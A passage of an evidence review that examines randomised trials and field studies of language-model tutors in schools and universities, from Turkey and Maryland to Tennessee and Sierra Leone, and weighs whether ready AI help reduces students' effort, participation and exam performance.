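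The practical reply shows that adding a chatbot can make some lessons and homework more engaging, which is a narrower claim than supporters often make. It does not show that a chatbot is the best way to do this, or that it would improve on a school where students already get prompt comments. The little evidence that compares chatbots with people is inconclusive. In a study that Chen and colleagues describe, Rüdian and colleagues (2025) gave 32 trainee teachers in Germany either a teacher's or a language model's comments on an essay, without saying which. The two groups did not differ significantly in how motivating they found the comments, but the study was small enough that it could easily have missed a real difference.

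Better comparisons are possible. Huang and colleagues tried to exclude studies in which the groups' learning methods differed in anything besides the language model, but they had to rely on the same incomplete descriptions that frustrated the critics. A more direct approach, used in the trial with trainee teachers and expert feedback, is to give the comparison group the best available alternative. At Harvard, a third group could have worked at home with the same videos and problems, plus printed step-by-step solutions. Its ratings would have shown how much of the half-point rise in engagement came from the chatbot.

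## The case that ready help reduces effort and participation

Most of the favourable evidence on motivation comes from students' ratings of how they felt. Critics of language-model tutors are more concerned with what students do. They argue that when students can get an answer or an explanation without effort, they stop doing the work they would have learned from. They also argue that students may withdraw from the rest of the course, for instance by skipping quizzes, discussions or exams.

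The claim about effort assumes that some difficulty is useful. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025), a review of 70 empirical studies, uses cognitive load theory to explain why. The theory separates the effort of making sense of a confusing presentation from the effort of fitting new ideas into what one already knows. A chatbot's clear explanation helps a student by sparing her the first kind of effort. It may also spare her the second, because a student who never gets stuck has no reason to stop and think. Fan and colleagues (2025) call this danger "metacognitive laziness".

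Students may also avoid effort even when they know it would do them good. Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024) suggest in *AI Meets the Classroom* that this is a problem of self-control, since people tend to prefer relief now to a reward later. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) argue in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* that language models can extend tutoring to more students only if students use them to reason through mistakes "rather than avoid effort". If the critics are right, Dana, who copies most of her algebra homework from a chatbot, will keep getting good marks for it while she learns less, and she may not notice until the exam.

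Ready help does not always reduce effort. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (2025), access to a tutor raised university students' test scores without displacing their reading.

### Practice and exams in a Turkish high school

The best-known evidence that ready answers can harm learning comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it in 2025, after a 2024 preprint titled *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

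In autumn 2023, nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11 took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's curriculum. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic at the board, and students worked through practice problems. They then took a closed-book exam in which every problem closely resembled one they had just practised.

The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of help during the practice period. Some classes had only their textbooks and notes, some had an open chatbot based on GPT-4, and the rest had a tutor with guardrails based on the same model. The tutor's instructions also contained the correct solution and a list of common mistakes. No students had any help in the exam.

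Adjusted for students' earlier grades, their teachers and a few other differences, the average scores were as follows:

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes only | 28% | 32% |
| Open chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Guard-railed tutor | 65% | 32% |

Students with the open chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than students without AI, but 17% lower in the exam. The exam loss was 5.4 marks out of 100, or about 0.19 SD, just below Kraft's threshold for a large effect. The guard-railed tutor raised practice scores by 127% but made no detectable difference in the exam. Both tools would have looked very successful to a teacher who saw only the practice work.

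The open chatbot may have done harm because students often used it to get answers, judging by the message logs. Bastani and colleagues sorted the first message that each student sent about each problem. In the first session with the open chatbot, 38% of these messages just repeated the question, 29% asked for the answer and 8% asked for help. By the fourth session, the shares were 26%, 36% and 9%, so students had not moved towards more thoughtful use. With the guard-railed tutor, the share that just repeated the question fell from 31% to 13%, and in the last session the most common first message was an attempted answer (24%), followed by a request for help (22%).

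Lower exam scores might also have come from the chatbot's mistakes. When the researchers asked it for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. It made reasoning errors in 42% of its replies and arithmetic errors in 8%. If students had learned faulty methods from it, they should have done especially badly on exam problems that matched the ones where it made reasoning errors. The researchers found no significant sign of this.

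They also found that the chatbot's arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did. High-school students who follow a solution step by step should be able to catch an arithmetic error, so this suggests that many were copying. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, Hamsa Bastani warns that people who use these tools as a crutch "won't actually build those fundamental skills" needed to use them well.

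The evidence of copying is indirect. Nobody watched students work or asked how hard they were thinking. Some students who pasted in a question may have wanted an explanation, although the researchers classed such messages as superficial. Practice scores also counted towards final grades, so copying a correct answer earned marks. The experiment is therefore a better guide to graded homework than to practice students do for its own sake.

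The study also provides no evidence on whether either tool changed students' motivation. In a background survey, students rated how much they enjoyed their mathematics classes, but the researchers did not use enjoyment as an outcome. Neither tool measurably affected attendance, but students at this ordinary school had little choice about going to class.

Students judged their own learning too favourably after each exam. Those with the open chatbot did worse than students without AI but did not think they had learned less or performed worse. Those with the guard-railed tutor thought they had performed better, although they scored about the same as students without AI. Students were also asked how many minutes of the exam they would give up for AI help. Those who had used the open chatbot offered about two minutes more than students without AI, and those who had used the guard-railed tutor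 offered nearly four minutes more. Students can evidently value a tutor that does not improve their exam results, or even lowers them.

### Asking for a solution and asking for an explanation

Lehmann and colleagues ran laboratory experiments in which copying could not improve students' grades. At a German university, 107 students, nearly all new to the programming language Python, had 45 minutes to learn its basics from 24 short lessons, each ending with an exercise. The researchers paid students €1 for every question they solved in a test afterwards, and nothing for the exercises. A randomly chosen group had ChatGPT in a window next to the lessons, but not during the test.

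The laboratory's computers accidentally blocked copying and pasting, so students had to type out anything they sent to the chatbot or took from it. Three weeks later, the researchers repeated the experiment with 69 other students who could copy and paste. Students with the chatbot sent an average of 7.7 messages, compared with 4.5 in the first experiment, and the share asking for a solution rose from 42% to 64%. The number of requests for explanations hardly changed. In the second experiment, 42% of the requests for a solution came before the student had attempted the exercise.

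The exercises were not graded, so students did not make these requests to earn marks. Some may have wanted to get through more lessons before time ran out. When copying was possible, students with the chatbot solved an average of 18.0 exercises, compared with 14.3 for students without it.

These students still learned at least as much as the others. When they could copy and paste, those with the chatbot solved 5.0 more questions in the final test than in a test at the start, while those without it solved 4.2 more. In the first experiment, the figures were 5.4 and 4.8. Neither difference was significant. Over 45 minutes, students could therefore hand over much of the work without learning measurably less overall. Some may have learned by studying the solutions they received as worked examples.

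Lehmann and colleagues argue that two opposite effects cancelled out. They divide learning into the number of topics a student covers and how well she understands each one. Among students with the chatbot, those who could copy and paste solved 1.7 more exercises than those who could not. But among students who had solved the same number of exercises, those who could copy and paste answered 1.4 fewer test questions. In their view, a student who asks for solutions covers more topics but understands each one less well.

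The comparison is weaker than it looks because it counts copied solutions as solved exercises. A student who copies ten solutions unsurprisingly knows less about them than a student who writes ten, but the copier might have solved only six by herself and learned no more in total.

The evidence in favour of explanations is also limited. Among students who had solved the same number of exercises, each request for an explanation was associated with about 0.25 more correct answers on the test, and each request for a solution with about 0.31 fewer. However, students chose what to ask, and those who asked for explanations may have differed from the others in ways the researchers did not measure. Without the adjustment for exercises solved, requests for explanations had no relationship with test scores.

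In a longer field study, the same team followed 113 graduate students at a Dutch university who took one of two programming courses in spring 2023, with graded homework each week for four or five weeks. The researchers could not see who used ChatGPT, so they generated 50 ChatGPT solutions to every homework question and measured how closely each student's code resembled the nearest one. They then used ChatGPT's outages as a natural experiment, because a student who happened to be working during an outage had less opportunity to copy, whatever her ability or motivation.

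Students whose earlier code was closer to ChatGPT's got lower grades on later questions. In the analysis based on outages, each earlier submission identical to a ChatGPT solution lowered later grades by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. At that rate, ten such submissions would lower grades by 0.6, which is hard to believe in courses where the average homework grade was 0.95, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size. The method detects only copied solutions, so the study provides no evidence about students who used ChatGPT for explanations.

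As in Turkey, students in the laboratory experiments overrated what they had learned. Among students whose test scores had improved by the same amount, those with the chatbot rated their learning about 0.34 points higher on a five-point scale than those without it. Two participants, however, wrote that they had learned nothing because they had relied on the chatbot too much.

Beginners may be at particular risk. Among students who scored below the median on the first test, those with the chatbot understood each topic less well than those without it. This result is also exploratory, and it compares students who had solved the same number of exercises. Superficial use may also become a habit. *Not All Students Engage Alike* (2026) reports that, across several institutions, students who used a tutor superficially tended to continue that way, while those who used it more deeply moved more freely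 between kinds of use. Deep use was more common at highly selective institutions.

### An optional chatbot in a free coding course

To test whether ready help makes students withdraw, researchers need a course that students are free to leave. For *The GPT Surprise*, Nie, Chandak and colleagues (2024) used Code in Place, a free online programming course with students in 146 countries. In spring 2023, they randomly divided the 5,831 students still active after the first week. At the start of the fourth week, 60% received an email about a new GPT-4 chatbot, which they could open from a button on the course's home page. The other 40% received neither the email nor the button.

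Nine days later, all students could take an optional four-hour exam. Of the students with access to the chatbot, 44.1% took it, compared with 48.4% of those without. The difference of 4.3 percentage points remained significant after a strict correction for multiple tests (p = 0.02). Completion of the sixth week's homework was also 4.6 points lower in the group with access, although the two groups had completed homework at similar rates before the chatbot was introduced. Attendance at the weekly classes fell by 2.8 points, but this drop was not significant after the correction.

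The fall in participation surprised the researchers because new features usually produce a novelty effect. Other experiments in the same course had announced new features in the same way, and participation had risen.

Only 14.2% of the students with access used the chatbot before the exam. If the email and the button had no effect on students who didn't use the chatbot, the users must account for the entire 4.3-point fall in exam participation, and their own rate must have dropped by 4.3 ÷ 0.142, or about 30 points. Since 62.4% of the users took the exam, about 93% of them would have had to take it without the chatbot, nearly twice the rate in the comparison group.

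Users were slightly more active than non-users before the chatbot arrived, but not by nearly enough to make 93% plausible. The figure could be partly due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the overall fall runs from 1.7 to 6.9 points. At the lower end, users' participation would have dropped by 12 points from about 74%, which is still a high starting rate.

Suppose instead that using the chatbot had no effect on whether students took the exam. Students in the comparison group who would have used the chatbot if offered it would then also have taken the exam at a rate of 62.4%. Since the comparison group's overall rate was 48.4%, the rate among its other students would have been about 46%. The rate among students who had access but never used the chatbot was 41.1%, so the offer alone would have reduced participation in this group by about 5 points.

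The truth could lie between these cases, but much of the fall probably came from students who never messaged the chatbot, and its ready answers cannot have reduced those students' effort.

The students who did use it were also unlikely to get ready-made answers. The researchers had put the homework assignments into GPT-4's instructions so that it would not readily solve them. They admit they did not test these safeguards thoroughly, but students tried to trick the chatbot into giving them answers in only 1% to 4% of conversations. Students most often used it to clarify a concept, which they did in 38% to 53% of conversations, depending on which sample questions they saw.

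The chatbot may have raised exam scores among the students who used it. Nie and colleagues estimate a gain of about 7 percentage points, but the 90% confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 14 points, and the result was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The estimate also assumes that offering students the chatbot could affect their scores only if they used it, and it relies on filled-in scores for the majority of students, who skipped the exam.

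### What the announcement may have done

If the announcement itself discouraged people, Nie and colleagues suggest that it did so by making some students doubt the point of learning to code. Nearly half the applicants had listed a job as a programmer among their reasons for taking the course, and an email about a machine that writes code could have made that goal seem less attainable or less worthwhile. In terms of self-determination theory, the email would have weakened an extrinsic motive without necessarily making programming less interesting.

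The pattern by age loosely fits this explanation. Exam participation was about 6 points lower with the offer among students aged 23 to 40, who are most likely to be looking for work, and about 1 point lower among those aged 18 to 22. It was also 7.5 points lower among students with moderate coding experience.

A further comparison the researchers offer in support is uninformative because it includes only students with access to the chatbot. Among them, those who wanted a programming job took the exam slightly less often than the others (43.4% against 44.7%), but that gap might have existed without the chatbot. The useful comparison would be between job-seekers with and without access.

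Other explanations are possible. Some students may distrust AI. Some may have chosen Code in Place because it is built around human teachers, and may have been disappointed when they were offered a chatbot. Others may have been discouraged that a machine could easily do what they found hard.

A more encouraging possibility is that the email introduced students to ChatGPT, and they left the course to learn with the public version because they preferred it. In a survey after the course, only about 2% of students said they had used ChatGPT outside the class, but those who had dropped out were probably the least likely to answer.

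The researchers also showed students a handout on the advantages and risks of language models before they used the chatbot. Some versions emphasised the benefits and others the dangers, but the emphasis made no significant difference to later engagement. Students who never opened the chatbot may not have seen the handout.

The result was the opposite among students from countries with a low score on the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines health, education and living standards. Of those with access, 42.3% took the exam, compared with 27.5% of those without. The 14.8-point difference is large, but the comparison involves only 180 people. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 29 points, and the result was far from significant after correction for multiple tests.

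Chatbot use alone cannot explain this gain. Only 16 of the 111 students with access (14.4%) used it, so it would have had to raise their participation by about 103 percentage points (14.8 ÷ 0.144), which is impossible. Either the announcement encouraged people who never used the chatbot, or chance produced much of the difference. Nie and colleagues point out that the same countries may have more trust in AI, but with so few students, chance is the simplest explanation.

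### A course assistant at the University of Maryland

The largest reported fall in participation comes from a university that used an AI tutor in ordinary, graded courses. Liu, Sweet and colleagues tested the tutor in autumn 2025 with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors, and released their results in October 2026 as *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the provost had asked for a trial before making the assistant available to all 40,000 students.

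The tutor ran on GPT-4o and drew its replies from course materials the instructor selected. Instructors could set it to give direct instruction or to act more like a tutor. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly assigned 15 of the 30 to add the tutor to their course websites. They analysed all the courses together and also made a stricter comparison between sections of exactly the same course.

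In the matched sections, final grades were 0.37 SD lower with the tutor, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 SD lower, but this difference was significant only at the 10% level. Homework scores were no better with the tutor and in some comparisons were worse.

Activity on the course website fell even further. In the matched sections, page views were 0.37 SD lower and the number of days students were active was 0.51 SD lower. Participation in online activities that instructors set, including assignments, quizzes and discussion replies, was 0.90 SD lower. The reductions were similar across all courses.

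Liu and colleagues also sorted students' requests to the tutor. About 73.8% sought information, explanations or solutions, 11.3% concerned practice and test preparation, and just 0.7% asked for feedback on the student's own work. The last figure suggests that few students used the tutor to improve work they had already done.

The large category is harder to interpret because it combines explanations and solutions. If Lehmann and colleagues are right, these have opposite effects on how well students understand a topic. A request for an exam date has no bearing on effort.

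Losses in final grades were more than twice as large among first-generation students, whose parents had not been to university, as among other students. Students with weaker high-school grades were generally more likely to use the tutor, though not all of these differences were significant. If the tutor did harm learning, it may have most harmed the students universities most want to help.

### Whether the Maryland students did less work

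Bartanen (2026) calls the trial important, but his title, *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, casts doubt on the obvious reading. Students may have done less work because they had the tutor, but lower activity on a website has other possible explanations.

One possible explanation for these declines is that students harmlessly substitute the tutor for course pages. A student who asks the tutor when an essay is due no longer needs to open the syllabus, so her page views fall although she has lost nothing. Liu and colleagues expected some of this substitution. It could explain much of the fall in page views and perhaps some of the fall in active days. It doesn't explain the fall in recorded participation well, because a student cannot submit an assignment or take a quiz by chatting with the tutor.

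*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, a working paper, concludes in its official abstract that the tutor "may displace" engagement with existing activities, while another version has "may reduce". If the tutor only displaced engagement, some of it should reappear in conversations with it, since a student who spends an hour asking the tutor good questions is still engaged. The mix of requests gives little sign that many students used it this way.

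The tutor may also have replaced some contact with people. In the courses that had it, students who used the tutor were more likely than those who did not to say that they now asked their instructor fewer questions and sent fewer messages. That could save everyone time, or it could weaken the sense of connection that self-determination theory treats as a basic need. Because students chose whether to use the tutor, the comparison does not establish that it caused the change.

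The instructors may also have changed their courses. They knew whether they had the tutor, and they controlled how much of the course took place online. An instructor who worried that students would use AI to write discussion posts might have moved discussions into class, and one who thought the tutor offered enough practice might have dropped a weekly quiz. Recorded participation would then fall even if students did everything they were assigned. Comparing the share of assigned activities that students completed, rather than the number, would help separate changes in students' effort from changes in what instructors assigned.

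Final grades are only a partly independent check, because instructors award them and often count quizzes, assignments and discussion posts towards them. A student who skips this work may lose marks without knowing any less about the subject. Instructors whose students had the tutor might also have graded more strictly if they suspected that AI had helped with the work. A common exam, marked by people who did not know which students had the tutor, would be better evidence about learning.

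The small number of instructors also limits what the trial can establish. If the researchers had assigned the 2,379 students individually, the standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference between the groups, would have been about 0.04 SD. But they assigned 30 instructors, each of whose students share the same teaching, deadlines and grading. If differences between instructors accounted for a fifth of the variation in grades, the standard error would be about 0.17 SD. A difference as large as 0.29 SD would then arise by chance about 9% of the time if the tutor had no effect. Comparing sections of the same course removes some of this variation but leaves fewer instructors to compare.

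Chance is less likely to explain a fall of 0.90 SD in participation. But instructors probably differ more in how much they put online than in how they grade, so this estimate is also less certain than you would expect from the number of students.

It is also unclear why an official tutor would have made ready answers much easier to get. By autumn 2025, most students used chatbots regularly, and those in the comparison sections could presumably open ChatGPT too. The trial therefore compared students who had a university-approved tutor and public chatbots with students who had only public chatbots. The university's approval may have made students more willing to rely on AI, and a tutor that knew the course materials may have replaced the course website more easily. Both explanations are compatible with the critics' view, but they attribute the decline partly to how the university introduced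 the tutor, not just to easy answers.

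## The case that most students barely use the tutor they are given

Some researchers doubt that students will use language-model tutors, though supporters and critics of the tutors both tend to assume they will. They see getting students to open the tutor as the first obstacle, since it can't interest students in a subject or do their work for them if they don't use it.

Asking a tutor for help takes some motivation. A student has to notice that she is confused, care enough to do something about it, put her confusion into words and read the reply. A keen student may do all this without much thought, but one who finds algebra dull is more likely to guess again or move on to the next problem. If so, a tutor can motivate only students who already have some motivation, and it will help the least motivated students least.

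In Code in Place, where the chatbot was optional, only 14.2% of the students with access used it before the exam. The favourable trials do not show whether students would use a tutor by choice, because the Harvard students used theirs at scheduled times and the Verona students were assigned it as homework.

### The five percent problem

Educational software had the same problem before chatbots. Laurence Holt named it the "5 percent problem" in the magazine *Education Next* in 2024. Barshay explains that only about one student in twenty typically uses a program as instructed, even if it works well for those who do. The others don't log in at home, or they sit idly through the time their school sets aside. Oreopoulos and Low note in *One Click Away* (2026) that the median American user of Khan Academy, a non-profit website with free lessons and exercises, practises for only a few hours a year.

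Low use also makes a tutor's effect easy to misjudge, because the most impressive results often compare the few heavy users with everyone else. Suppose a school gives 100 students a tutor that teaches them nothing. Twenty of the students are keen on mathematics and will gain 10 points on the year's test with or without the tutor, and the other 80 will gain 5. Fifteen of the keen students use the tutor heavily, along with five of the others. The heavy users gain an average of (15 × 10 + 5 × 5) ÷ 20 = 8.75 points, while the remaining 80 students gain about 5.3. The gap of more than three points looks like an effect of the tutor, but it comes entirely from which students chose to use it.

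A researcher can reduce this error by comparing students with similar earlier test scores, but two students with the same score may still differ in how much they like the subject. The error is worse when the outcome is motivation itself. If the school asked its students how much they enjoyed mathematics, the heavy users would give higher ratings because their enjoyment had led them to use the tutor more, and a careless reader would conclude that the tutor had caused the enjoyment.

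### Khanmigo in Tennessee

Oreopoulos and Low avoided this problem with a randomised trial in Hamilton County, Tennessee, over the two school years from 2024 to 2026. Students who had fallen behind in mathematics already attended a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight led by a teacher or specialist. In each of 18 middle schools, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy exercises, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, available throughout. The trial had 53 grade groups, 28 with the programme and 25 without.

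Khanmigo is a tutor with guardrails. For most of the trial, students opened it by clicking an icon on the exercise page. They could click suggested requests instead of typing their own. The tutor was free for students, the sessions were compulsory, and a teacher was in the room. If students did not use it, lack of access could hardly be the reason.

The programme got students to practise. Students in the chosen grades spent about 30 minutes a week on Khan Academy, including those who had caught up and left the remedial sessions. In the second year, students still attending the sessions averaged 45 minutes. The software changed what students did in the sessions but didn't affect attendance, which was 94% with and without the programme.

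Test scores rose by about 0.06 SD more per school year in the chosen grades than in the others. This estimate combines both years and is significant only at the 10% level. The gain was close to zero in the first year and 0.08 SD in the second, and the second-year gain was significant at the 5% level. Both the combined and second-year figures fall near the bottom of the range between Kraft's small and large effects.

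In a blog post about the trial, Khan Academy prefers a third figure, 0.14 SD, which is the estimated effect of a full year in the programme. Oreopoulos and Low calculated it by dividing the second-year gain by the share of the time (61%) that students spent in the remedial sessions. This assumes that students stopped benefiting once they left the sessions, so 0.14 is too high if they continued to benefit. On the other hand, as Khan Academy points out, many students in the comparison grades were using other practice software. In 14 of the 18 schools, it was part of some or all of their remedial lessons.

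All these gains are about what one would expect from practice software with no AI tutor. Earlier field experiments with such software generally found effects of 0.05 to 0.20 SD. The comparison is more direct per hour of practice, which raised scores by about 0.007 SD in Tennessee. Eames and colleagues studied Khan Academy without Khanmigo and estimated a gain of 0.005 SD per hour on average, and nearly 0.009 SD in the classrooms where students mastered the most skills per hour of practice.

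This resemblance is weak evidence against the tutor. The 95% confidence interval for the Tennessee figure runs from about zero to 0.015 SD per hour, so Khanmigo could have added nothing or doubled the value of an hour's practice. The study without Khanmigo was also not randomised and covered a wider range of students. To isolate the tutor's effect, researchers would need to give some students the same exercises without it, as Oreopoulos and colleagues did in a companion experiment in the same district.

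### What students sent to the tutor

The logs are stronger evidence that conversation with Khanmigo contributed little, because students talked to it so little. Oreopoulos and Low matched the messages of 563 students in the second year to records of their exercises. Of these students, 96% sent Khanmigo at least one message, but the median student messaged it on only a third of the days she practised. She messaged it in 14% of exercise sessions (the time from starting one exercise to starting the next) and in 17% of the sessions in which she made a mistake, so making a mistake hardly changed how likely she was to ask for help.

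Conversations that did start were not always brief. In sessions with both a mistake and a message, the median student contribution was three messages and the average was 6.5. The content was thinner. The researchers used fixed rules and a language model to sort the messages into five kinds. Their examples, apart from the suggested request, are paraphrases:

| Kind of message | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
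| Answer to one of Khanmigo's questions, with little or no explanation | 39.4% | "6 x 8" |
| Click on a suggested request | 24.2% | "Help me check my answer." |
| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% | "what is perpendicular?" |
| Minimal effort, such as giving up or asking for the answer | 12.6% | "idk" |
| Unrelated to the task | 9.3% | A request for an essay about the history of pizza |

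The students sent about 94,000 messages during exercises, an average of 168 each over the school year. Of these, 14.5% were mathematical questions or pieces of reasoning, or about 24 per student. The typical student sent fewer, because a small number of heavy users raised the average.

The largest category is hard to judge. A student who types "6 x 8" may be making as little effort as she can, or she may be doing exactly what the tutor asked. Khanmigo teaches by asking questions, many of which have short answers, and a student could think hard before entering a single number. Oreopoulos and Low acknowledge that the messages alone cannot distinguish these cases. The messages show only that students seldom asked a mathematical question or explained a step.

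Between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, students still in the remedial sessions increased their weekly practice from 42 to 48 minutes but still had about 2.6 chats a week. On 29 January 2026, Khan Academy changed the software so that the chat opened by default shortly after the page loaded. If having to open the chat themselves had been the main obstacle, students should then have sent more messages. The researchers found no detectable change in how often students wrote to Khanmigo or in how much they wrote once they started. The study compared the periods before and after the change and had no group that kept the old version, so something else could have hidden a small effect.

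According to Oreopoulos and Low, three years after Khanmigo's launch Khan Academy's leaders also acknowledged that it had been "a non-event" for most students, who often struggled to think of what to ask. In 2026 Khan Academy redesigned the software again so that Khanmigo would start by itself during practice, but schools received the new version after the trial.

### Whether silence means a lack of motivation

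Oreopoulos and Low measured test scores and use of the software. They did not report asking students how motivated they were, whether they enjoyed the sessions or what they thought of Khanmigo. They still attribute the shortage of dialogue less to the tutor than to "a lack of interest in attention and learning". That reading of the logs is plausible and fits earlier research on help-seeking. Struggling students are the least likely to ask for help unprompted, partly because the effort is immediate and the benefit of understanding one more problem is small and distant.

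The logs fit other explanations too. Students can correct many of their mistakes alone, so there is no reason to expect them to consult a tutor after each one. The exercises were also set at each student's current level, which should have made serious difficulties less common. A student who did get stuck had a teacher nearby with only a few other students, and asking aloud may have been quicker than typing. Some students may have wanted an explanation from Khanmigo, received another question, and stopped using it. All these students would look alike in the logs, though only some of them lacked interest in mathematics.

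A short questionnaire could have separated some of these explanations. If students who never wrote to Khanmigo enjoyed mathematics as much as those who often did, low motivation would be a poor explanation for not writing. Asking the same questions in the comparison grades would have shown whether the programme changed students' interest in the subject. The largest and longest of these school trials therefore provides good evidence about how much students used the tutor, but no evidence about how they felt.

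Some evidence from the trial suggests that heavy use and success go together for reasons that have little to do with the tutor. Within the chosen grades, students who had more chats each week made slightly more progress, but this association disappeared when Oreopoulos and Low compared students who had mastered the same number of skills. Students who practised productively also chatted more, and the practice rather than the chatting predicted their scores. Students chose how much to practise and chat, so even the link between practice and scores may partly reflect how keen they were.

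### A reading platform with and without a helper

Students who don't use a tutor on their own might use it if a person encourages them. Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Access is Not Enough*, which reports two randomised trials with younger children. The children used an AI platform that gave them stories to read, with individual instruction and feedback, and was closer to a reading course than to a homework chatbot. In both trials, most of the children came from low-income families.

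The first trial took place at five after-school sites, with 174 children in grades 1 to 5, and the second during the school day at two schools, with 181 children in grades 1 to 3. Some children were assigned to use the platform alone for two 30-minute sessions a week. The others worked in small groups with a human helper, who was a staff member at the after-school sites and an older pupil in the schools. The helpers encouraged the children and fixed technical problems during about 15 minutes on the platform, but did not teach reading. They also led a ten-minute check-in beforehand and a short discussion afterwards.

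Among children without a helper, only 61% ever used the platform in the after-school trial and 53% in the school trial. Their average use, counting those who never logged in, was 2.2 minutes a week in the after-school trial and 5.2 in the school trial. The platform's provider says that children typically begin to benefit at 30 minutes a week. Children who did log in averaged 13 minutes after school and 26 minutes in school in the weeks when they used the platform, but they used it in only four or five weeks, on average, of programmes that lasted between 14 and 31 weeks.

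Children with a helper spent more time on the platform even though their sessions allowed half as much time for it. The difference was about one minute a week in the after-school trial, significant only at the 10% level, and 4.4 minutes in the school trial. Helpers did not increase the share of children who ever logged in.

Engagement, which Robinson and colleagues define as the number of stories a child read each week, rose by 71% in the first trial and 80% in the second. In the first trial, held after school, it rose from 0.28 to 0.48, or from about one story every three and a half weeks to one every two. In the second, held in schools, it rose from about one story a week to two. This measures only behavioural engagement. The count would be the same whether a child read another story because she liked the last one or because the person beside her suggested it.

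Reading scores did not improve. The estimated effects were −0.05 and −0.13 SD, and neither was significant. The helpers added about 22 minutes of use in total over the after-school programme and 98 minutes over the school programme, so a gain from so little extra reading would have been surprising.

The children who used the platform without a helper tended to be better readers already and were less likely to receive special education. Researchers who compare users with non-users can therefore mistake these existing differences for effects of the platform. The pattern also suggests that an optional tutor could widen the gap between strong and weak readers.

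Nearly half of the children never used the platform during sessions that were supposed to be set aside for it, and this was probably partly due to adults as well as to the children's motivation. To spend half an hour on a laptop, a six-year-old needs someone to hold the session, hand out the devices and help her log in. Results differed a good deal between sites, and in the school with the highest use, children without a helper averaged 18 minutes a week. Robinson and colleagues also suggest that staff may have excused some children with special educational needs.

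### Two problems a week in Arizona

A mathematics website called Goblins seems to have reached far more than 5% of students. Barshay reports that about 6,000 middle-school students in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access to it in the 2025–26 school year. Teachers chose the problems, and an AI tutor helped students work through them step by step. Students could type to the tutor, draw on a shared whiteboard or talk to a cartoon version of their own teacher, which could answer in English, Spanish and several other languages.

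Half of the students solved at least two problems a week with Goblins, or more than 50 over the year. They scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end mathematics test than similar students who used it less or not at all. Jing Liu, who led the study and also the trial at the University of Maryland, believes the talking avatar "made the students want to use it". Goblins also appeared to reach some groups that are often hard to engage, including students with disabilities and English learners.

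The result depends heavily on what counts as use. Two problems a week is a low threshold. Only 6% of the students used Goblins for half an hour a week, a more common recommendation for educational software, so by that standard Goblins has the five percent problem too. The Tennessee students averaged about half an hour a week, but they were required to attend daily sessions.

It is also unclear whether the two problems reflect the student's choice or the teacher's. Some teachers assigned Goblins to whole classes and others ignored it, so a student could miss the threshold because her teacher never assigned her any problems, or meet it without any interest because she was told to do the work. Since all the students had the same avatar, there is no way to tell whether they would have done less without it.

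The higher test scores are even less informative about the tutor. The study did not assign students to Goblins at random, so those who did more problems may have been keener on mathematics or had more organised teachers. Accelerate, the non-profit that commissioned the study, hopes to follow it with a randomised trial. For now, the most useful finding is that half of a large group of ordinary students will do a small amount of practice when teachers can easily set it.

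### Whole lessons with a chatbot in Sierra Leone

Stronger evidence against the pessimistic view comes from a trial in which teachers made talking with the tutor the main activity of the lesson. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the trial, which Google ran with the organisation Fab AI in 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. It covered 1,763 students aged 13 or over in 48 mathematics classes. Half of the classes, chosen at random, used Guided Learning in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks, and the other half had ordinary lessons. Guided Learning is a mode of Google's Gemini chatbot that mostly asks questions and gives hints.

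Before each session, teachers set an aim and wrote opening prompts for students to type. Students worked in pairs on one tablet or computer. One typed while the other took notes and helped with the thinking, and they swapped roles in the next lesson. The teacher walked around to help, and the class discussed the work at the end. Each school also had a full-time monitor who charged the devices and dealt with technical problems.

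Google had asked for 12 hours of use per class, and 69% of students reached that total. Classes averaged about 15 hours. The research team had expected much less use because it knew about the five percent problem. Mathematics scores rose by 0.26 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. Ghahramani (2026) announced the trial for Google DeepMind in June, in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, and said its purpose was to measure the effect on students' progress in mathematics.

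The hours come mainly from attendance records, and the teacher decided when the class would use Gemini, so they do not measure students' willingness to use a tutor. A student who sat for 12 hours beside a partner who was using Gemini would be counted as using it for 12 hours. The extra hours in some classes suggest that teachers liked the sessions, which matters for adoption but is weaker evidence about the students.

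Students' conversations with the tutor stayed on the subject for 97% of messages. Conversations aimed at building understanding or skill accounted for 91% of messages over the whole trial. Those in which students mainly wanted an answer accounted for 25% in the first week but only 5% overall. These figures look much better than the Tennessee ones, but the two studies measured different things. Google's team used a Gemini model to classify each conversation by its overall aim, so a string of one-word replies could count as an attempt to build skill. The teachers' opening prompts also steered students towards building understanding or skill.

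Students had equal access to the lessons, but those who started with stronger mathematics gained more, by an extra 0.2 SD for each SD in their starting scores. All of the overall gain came from grade 8, where scores rose by about 0.35 SD. Grade 7 scores fell slightly, although that result comes from only 16 classes. Google suspects that motivation, reading and familiarity with computers limited how much weaker students gained from the sessions. If so, scheduling time with a tutor does not ensure that every student is able or willing to learn from it.

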